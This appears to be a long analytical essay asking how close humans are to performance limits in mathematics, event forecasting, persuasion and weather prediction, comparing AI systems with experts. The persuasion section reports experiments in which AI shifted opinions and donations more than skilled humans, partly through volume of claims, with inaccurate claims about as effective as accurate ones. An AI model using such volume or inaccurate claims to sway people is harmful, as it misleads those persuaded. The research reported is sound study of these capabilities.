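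About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those proofs are very unlikely to contain a mistake, though someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day of the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

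Many of the 372 families may provide little evidence about the limits of human skill. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, nobody had tried those questions before. The solutions to problems on Thomas Bloom's list are much better evidence, because he chose the problems for their difficulty before anyone knew which ones a machine could solve.

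OpenAI's most famous result is harder to classify. In September 2026 the same model produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of seven that carry a $1 million prize. But Martin Hairer says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that human mathematicians were already close to an answer, and that the field expected this to be the next of the seven to be solved. Two of those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice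 generate de un model AI*. If people were about to solve the problem anyway, the proof shows that the machine was faster, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on what people can do.

### Learning from the proofs

These results make it very likely that the best mathematicians were well below the task limit, even on problems that many of them had worked on. It is less clear how far they were from the biological limit. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that most solutions combine known ideas in a new way. In principle, a person who knew the right two papers could have found such a combination. This supports the view that the burden of knowledge held people back, but the machines also made far more attempts than any person could, so their wide reading can't be the only reason they succeeded.

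A few early signs suggest that mathematicians can learn from machine proofs, as chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero's moves. While trying to understand the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Thomas Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural. Mathematicians have learned much less so far from the Navier–Stokes proof, which is 166 pages long. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could still help the field after serious rewriting; if so, the obstacle is partly bad exposition.

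Proving theorems is also only part of mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. No benchmark of existing problems tests this skill. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the OpenAI manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. This may mean people are still better at choosing questions, but nobody has reported how many of thirty human papers he would have found relevant.

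## Forecasting world events

Unlike in mathematics, chance may severely limit performance in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, so they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at predicting geopolitical events. A forecaster's score alone can't show how severe the limit is, so the evidence comes from comparing ordinary forecasters with people whom researchers selected, trained and organised, and from comparing the best human forecasters with machines.

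Most of these comparisons use the Brier score, the average of a forecaster's squared errors over many questions. Suppose a forecaster answers four questions:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 20% | Did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 70% | Happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 40% | Happened | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |

The average is 0.50 / 4, or 0.125. This is half the 0.25 that someone who always says 50 per cent would score, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. Most of this forecaster's error comes from the last question, but 40 per cent may not have been a mistake. If the event really had a 40 per cent chance, nobody could have given a better forecast, and the expected score on that question was 0.24.

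### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, who had only public information, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. After the first year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent, about 60 people, superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen.

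Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). The training figure comes from a 2016 paper by Welton Chang and colleagues.

| What the project did | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Picked the top 2 per cent | Brier scores about a third lower than other volunteers' in the first year |
| Gave less than an hour of training | Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent lower |
| Put volunteers in ordinary teams | 23 per cent more accurate than working alone |
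| Put superforecasters in teams together | 50 per cent more accurate than the year before |

The figures for training and ordinary teams are the most reliable, because the project assigned volunteers at random. Luck explains some of the figure in the first row, since the project chose people for doing well in that same year. But about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2 per cent expected from luck alone. The last row combines the effect of better teammates with any extra effort people made once they knew they were exceptional.

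According to an article in the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The project gained more accuracy by combining forecasts. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone with both pieces should say 84 per cent, because the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9). The project therefore gave more weight to its better forecasters and then moved the average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Tetlock and Gardner report that its forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

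The comparison with professional intelligence analysts is less clear. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says superforecasters did about 30 per cent better than analysts with access to classified information, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research traced this claim to a comparison of two different methods. The volunteers' forecasts were combined using the project's best method, while the analysts' forecasts were taken from prices on an internal prediction market, where they traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. When the volunteers also used a market, the two groups did about equally well.

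The volunteers may not have been better forecasters than the analysts. But a better way of combining public forecasts still beat the analysts' market, so some of the market's errors were avoidable. Intelligence forecasting was therefore below the task limit when the tournament began. The gain from an hour of training shows that most volunteers were well below their biological limit.

Whether the superforecasters themselves had much room to improve is less clear. They came from a pool of only a few thousand volunteers. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 3 million people should be about 1.5 standard deviations more able than the best of 3,000. Since the tournament, more people have taken up forecasting, and a team called Samotsvety claims to beat ordinary superforecasters consistently.

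### Football games and film takings

The best evidence for a low ceiling comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and two colleagues. They compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for American football games and films' box-office takings. The markets' typical error was only 3 per cent smaller than the models' for football and 6 per cent smaller for films. If thousands of people betting their own money can hardly beat a formula, perhaps both are close to the smallest error possible.

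Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in August 2026 that these percentages look small partly because of what the study compared. The football model already included each team's win-loss record and which team was at home. Adding the win-loss record to home advantage had improved the forecasts by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved them by another 0.4, half as much as knowing how good the teams were. The film model included how many screens would show each film and how many people had searched for it online, which was already enough to distinguish a blockbuster from a small independent film.

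Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and Reeves had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis for games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing record, which made up 37 per cent of the data. The two betting markets had typical errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the win-loss model had 13.5, so the markets' advantage was still small.

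World events seem more predictable than football. The football markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50 per cent. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast mostly political, economic and scientific questions, the professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. Even a mismatch in sport may be no more certain than 90 to 10, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for the many geopolitical questions that are closer to 99 to 1.

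Always saying 50 per cent is an easy standard to beat, though. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in a recent Metaculus tournament resolved as No, so someone who answered 33 per cent every time would have scored 0.22 without reading the questions. A fair repeat of the 2010 study would compare skilled forecasters with a simple statistical model of world events, and Alexander doesn't offer one.

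The football result itself may still hold. Alexander asked an AI system to repeat the analysis with modern sports bets on much larger markets, and the system reported almost the same small advantage. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result. If the result is right, sports betting has been close to its task limit for years.

### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. To guess how far, he uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety between 40 and 50. He then makes three estimates of the highest possible score:

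- Suppose the best AI improves on the best people by as much as the markets of 2010 improved on simple models. The limit is then 56.
- Suppose it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on professional superforecasters. The limit is then 65.
- Suppose people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect play, which he takes to be three pawns. He says three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and replaces that gap with the one between Samotsvety and the professionals. The limit is then about 85.

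The last two estimates depend heavily on how good Samotsvety is. Alexander takes the upper figure of 50 from the team's own record, which he calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With 50, the gap to the professionals is 15 points, and adding that to 50 gives his second estimate of 65. With 40, the gap is only 5 points, so the second estimate falls to 45 and the third to about 55.

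The chess comparison is also weak because handicap matches don't support a single figure in pawns, and there is no particular reason to expect people to be equally far from the limit in forecasting and chess. Alexander admits that he guessed some of the reference points, that he used AI to help with the arithmetic, and that none of the estimates is convincing. They are best read as examples of what moderate progress would look like.

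Even the highest of Alexander's three estimates would remove only about a quarter of the market's error on its most uncertain questions. He calculates that when the market prices an event at 50 per cent and the event happens, forecasters at his three limits would on average have said 54, 56 and 62 per cent. If such a forecaster is calibrated, the expected Brier score on questions of this kind is 0.5 × (1 − c), where c is the average probability given to events that happen. That gives 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. Alexander thinks an improvement of this size would still be valuable to someone who wants to know whether a chance is nearer 55 or 75 per cent.

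### Parity on ForecastBench

AI forecasters offer a more direct test, because they have improved quickly and may soon show whether the best human forecasters can be beaten. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 soldiers by a certain date.

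*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that when the benchmark began, the best AI models were only about as accurate as the median forecast of the general public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that by October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had a score of 0.081. The model's error was 60 per cent lower than that from always forecasting 50 per cent, and the superforecasters' error was 68 per cent lower. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

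In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in the preliminary results.

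The institute said the results were more consistent with parity between humans and AI than with a lead for AI. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since then. To compare the two, the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

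### A baseline from July 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the question, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. This objection is serious, given the effect of teamwork in the original tournament. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that most of the company's clients need more than a yes-or-no forecast.

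The comparison also favoured the humans because it set single AI models against the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. This matters less for newer systems such as Cassi's, which also combines several models.

Good Judgment's objection about copying is harder to answer. ForecastBench gives participants a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that it repeated the price on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies a good forecast can appear to match skilled humans without having any forecasting skill.

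In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined how much the AI systems improved on market prices. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest to beating the market. The institute's own baseline models scored 68 when shown the market price and 51.5 when not, on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

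The superforecasters also saw the prices, but they seem to have improved on them. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If that advantage is real, at least a sixth of the market's error was avoidable, which is evidence against a ceiling at the level of market prices. However, the sample is small, and the result isn't significant after correction for all 527 tests.

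Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a 100 per cent chance of a cut and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92 per cent would still have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one decision like this gives almost no information about who forecasts better.

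### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has run more recent comparisons that answer some of these objections. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and ten leading AI bots made forecasts on the same 99 questions, which were a mix of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

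Metaculus combined each group's forecasts and scored the bots against the professionals with the formula

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, for example 41 per cent instead of 50. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

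| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin, which was true of the 2025 results but no longer true by the spring. The best individuals still have a small advantage. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

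These results are good evidence that the bots match the humans, even when the humans work together and the bots can't copy them. But the results apply only to short-term questions. In the spring tournament, every question resolved within about five months.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest, has had more publicity but is a weaker test, because most entrants are amateurs. In 2025 the best bot came 25th in one cup and eighth out of 549 entrants in the next, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The second of those cups had only 60 questions. In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours building his bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In *Telling the Future* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who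 works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

Trading profits are another kind of evidence, because someone who consistently beats a market must be correcting some of its errors. A developer behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is about 16 doublings, and a gambler who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would win them all about once in 65,000 attempts. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so a few could make such gains by luck. A trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than others, without being better at forecasting.

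### Why parity does not settle the question

Parity between AI and the best human forecasters in 2026 would be expected whether forecasting has a ceiling near the human level or none until far above it, because a machine that starts below the best humans has to match them before it can surpass them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has not clearly outperformed trained teams, but the real test is whether it does so later.

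A plateau would support them if it lasted several years while AI models kept improving at other tasks. It would be most convincing if systems built in different ways, with access to more information, all stopped at about the same error on questions that had no market price to copy. The bots' scores were nearly the same in spring and summer 2026, but two seasons are far too few to show a plateau.

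Even a long plateau could have another cause. Most AI forecasters use the same few language models and read the same news, so they may share mistakes, as professional Go players did before AlphaGo. Human forecasters also use AI for research now, so humans and machines could improve together and stay level. The machines' progress therefore has to be measured against a fixed standard. ForecastBench's published scores don't provide one, because their scale depends on the difficulty of the whole set of questions. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed.

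If AI teams beat professional teams by a clear margin, season after season, on questions chosen in advance, that would refute a ceiling near the human level. A small lead would take a long time to confirm. The margin of error in the spring tournament was about 3.6 points either way, and reducing it to 1 point would take around 1,300 questions instead of 99. A confirmed lead would show that people were below the task limit. To show that they were also below the biological limit, human forecasters would have to study the machines' methods and then forecast better without the machines.

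Some of the remaining errors look avoidable. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters can't read some web pages and sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the best forecasters, human and AI, had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. That summer they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar prize problems in mathematics that year, a few months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, so that miss alone proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a mistake that forecasters could correct. Some experts instead think the errors amount to a single piece of bad luck, because advances in AI tend to happen at the same time.

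Other kinds of forecasting are almost untested. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts over decades are even harder to check, because researchers would have to wait that long for the answers.

The institute is trying to avoid part of this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, count how often each outcome occurs, and change one decision to see its effect. The counts give them a good estimate of the true probability, which no forecaster of real events has, and of the irreducible error. They could then directly measure how far a forecaster is from the task limit, though only for events in the game.

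## Persuasion

Persuasion is the other task at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do no better than trained people, at least when the goal is to make someone act against their own interest. It is easier to study than forecasting because researchers don't have to wait for events. They can ask people for their opinion, have someone try to change it, and ask again, using a control group to measure how much opinions would have changed anyway.

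Early comparisons found rough parity between AI and human experts. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 participants, found that political messages written by GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 per cent of 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters, and ranked sixth of the 21 by average score. But the first experiment used one-way messages, and the second measured who raters thought had won rather than whether anyone changed their mind. AI seems to be more persuasive when it can reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation shifted opinions more than a single message from the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

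### Five groups of persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and people persuade others in live conversation. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for up to ten turns and rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

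The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions, compared with the non-political chat, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
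| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament was a search for talent, much like the one that produced the superforecasters. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people from an online survey site held 9,475 conversations, and those who shifted opinions most advanced. The team invited roughly the top 10 per cent to the main experiment. This group was about 50 per cent more persuasive than random laypeople, but selection may not explain the whole difference, because they also had three hours of practice, four days' notice and a chance at a £1,000 prize.

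The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies by vote, and the team paid them to research the policies for about eight hours each. They had debated competitively for an average of nearly nine years, but did only about one point better than the tournament winners, a difference that could be due to chance. The canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, did about as well as the tournament winners.

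None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, four points less than AI. From the spread within each group, Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that another tournament winner would have a 0.09 per cent chance of beating AI. That is about one winner in 1,100, or one entrant in 11,000. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have about 4,500 people who could match AI. The calculation extrapolates a bell curve far beyond the 87 people it describes, so it is weak evidence that such people exist, but it does show that testing a few hundred persuaders can't establish a biological limit.

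### Eight hours with the machine that beat them

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, which tested whether they could learn from AI, as Go professionals did. A tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written in their place at any point in their earlier conversations. It also showed them how far each of those conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, which was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were.

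Afterwards, their messages were 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more checkable claims. But in a direct comparison, the debaters' estimated improvement was only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The gain looks slightly larger in the table, partly because 13 of the original debaters did not return. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the team compared the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment.

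Eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over nine years, and Go players had years to study their programs. So the result doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training. But it suggests that the debaters weren't missing a simple trick, since they could see exactly what the AI would have said and still couldn't match it.

### An AI slowed to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that wrote about 51 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before replying. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the team reset the target every day to correct the running average. For example, if the messages had averaged 61 words halfway through, the target for the second half would have been 41.

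The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. If the AI had chosen or phrased its arguments better, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote messages of human length. The tie suggests that the debaters' words were about as persuasive as the AI's, and that the AI normally won because it produced far more of them. People seem to be limited here by throughput, in the sense used for the brain.

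The content of the conversations offers some support. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. That is only a correlation, but other researchers have tested the effect of facts by experiment. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive.

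The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The debaters' 54 per cent increase was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies a rise from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only matched their persuasiveness. Either each human claim was more persuasive, or the number of claims matters less than the correlation suggests.

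Long, rapid messages might also persuade for reasons unrelated to the information in them. They give the reader less chance to think of counterarguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and they may make the writer seem knowledgeable. Participants did not check the claims very carefully. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who received more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

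The slowed AI may also have been a weaker opponent than necessary. It was instructed to persuade by providing information, a strategy that suits long messages. An AI trained to write persuasive 50-word messages might have beaten the debaters, in which case people would be behind in quality as well as speed. Differences between AI models also suggest that speed isn't the only factor, since all of them write much faster than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

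Some of the human disadvantage came from the rules of the experiment. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. If pasting had been allowed, a debater with prepared paragraphs could have sent 300 words in seconds. Five or six well-coordinated debaters, each writing part of the answer, could have matched the AI's message length in 95 seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for teams and simple automated tools, so a fair test would have to include both.

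Throughput is still the best explanation of AI's lead over a person who composes each reply from scratch. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is roughly 3 bits per second, less than a third of the rate of a fast typist who already has the text. Faster typing would help somewhat, but nobody can compose a well-researched 300-word argument in a second. The best people may be fairly close to their biological limit in this kind of conversation, but they are clearly below the task limit.

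### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and 18 of its canvassers took part. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

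The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The canvassers also had the advantage of knowing the cause, although they were used to asking for money in person.

It is less clear that throughput explains this result, because the team didn't test a slowed AI. Several of the same researchers had found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that changes in attitude and behaviour were unrelated. Providing information about an issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. The donation experiment instead used information about the effects of giving, so the two results are compatible. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers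 on six other techniques that might encourage giving, such as helping people plan how to act, but these ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

The result is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Their objection to the £20 test applies more strongly to £1, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A person who gives away 20 pence to help children loses almost nothing and may be glad to have given it. AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of about £36 each.

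A better test would have participants give up something they wanted to keep, for a purpose they would reject on reflection. Few ethics committees would allow a realistic version, though researchers could perhaps try to persuade people to choose a plainly worse payment and refund them afterwards. The test would also need different human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Fraudsters also have more practice than canvassers at getting people to act against their own interest.

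The prediction still stands, mostly because these experiments didn't test it. The evidence is much weaker for the essay's broader claim that people are already near the limit in persuasion. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with eight or nine for champion debaters. Irreducible error can't explain the difference, because both argued about the same policies with people from the same pool.

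### Speech, time and attention

All of these conversations took place in text, which may exaggerate AI's advantage. People speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times the rate at which the debaters wrote, and listeners can't follow speech that is far faster. If AI leads because it produces more words in the same time, its lead should shrink when both sides have to talk. Face-to-face contact might help people further by building rapport, but the effect may not be large. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and a 2025 study in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. They also note that persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas a message from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective.

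Most of the change in opinion did not last. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, a new offer of £1 to its participants showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A single conversation with AI has therefore been shown to produce a lasting change of opinion only about 1.5 points larger than one with a human persuader. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

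Critics of the research mostly accept the experimental results but doubt their importance outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest, given that AI can write almost for free.

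Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections that November and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is poor evidence about conversation, because advertisements aren't interactive and many other things affect polling errors. His figures from one campaign's text-message chatbot are more relevant. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand targeted. Getting a stranger to start talking is a large part of a canvasser's skill, and the experiments could not measure it because every participant had already agreed to a conversation.

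## Weather services and the limit of predictability

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead any method could forecast the weather, whereas nobody can calculate how persuasive the best possible conversation would be. The estimate comes from the physics of the atmosphere, so it is a task limit. Weather services also check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, which gives them far more feedback than forecasters of political events get. The range of the best current forecasts and the limit can therefore both be stated in days.

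Meteorologists usually score forecasts by comparing predicted and observed maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. These maps show where the large weather systems are. The score, called the anomaly correlation, measures how well the predicted departures from the seasonal average match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, one with no information scores about 0, and meteorologists usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score.

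### Why small errors grow

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure all over the world. The computer calculates how these will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. The starting estimate always contains errors, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. A small error in the wind puts warm air in the wrong place, which makes the pressure wrong and increases the error in the wind. The error grows roughly in proportion to its own size, so it doubles at regular intervals.

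The doubling of errors does not by itself set a final limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. If errors double every two days, halving the starting error keeps the forecast useful for two more days, and halving it again adds another two. Better measurements would keep extending the forecast, though each extension would be harder to achieve.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed why each improvement in measurement may extend weather forecasts by less than the one before. Weather consists of motions of very different sizes, and errors in the small ones grow much faster. An error in one cloud soon ruins the forecast for that cloud, then spreads to the storm around it, and eventually to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Each refinement of the instrument network removes smaller errors, but those that remain take less time than before to grow to the size just removed.

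In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size divides this time by about 1.6. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from systems half the largest size to the largest. The steps before that take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.2 days and so on, and infinitely many steps add up to only

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 2<sup>−2/3</sup>) ≈ 13.5 days.

The four longest steps account for 11.4 days, so perfect measurements of everything smaller would add only about two more days. The five-day figure is only an example, but Lorenz used his own figures to calculate that individual clouds are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Beyond that limit, the error in forecasting any particular day cannot be reduced.

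Lorenz's result depends on how much energy the small motions have. If they had much less, every step would take about as long as the one before, and the total time would have no limit. His model also left out friction and the process that creates storms outside the tropics, so it is more useful for explaining why there might be a horizon than for estimating how far off it is.

The two-week figure is older and comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a recollection of this work by a writer who sees no reason for the limit to be a fixed number, since it should vary with region, season and height.

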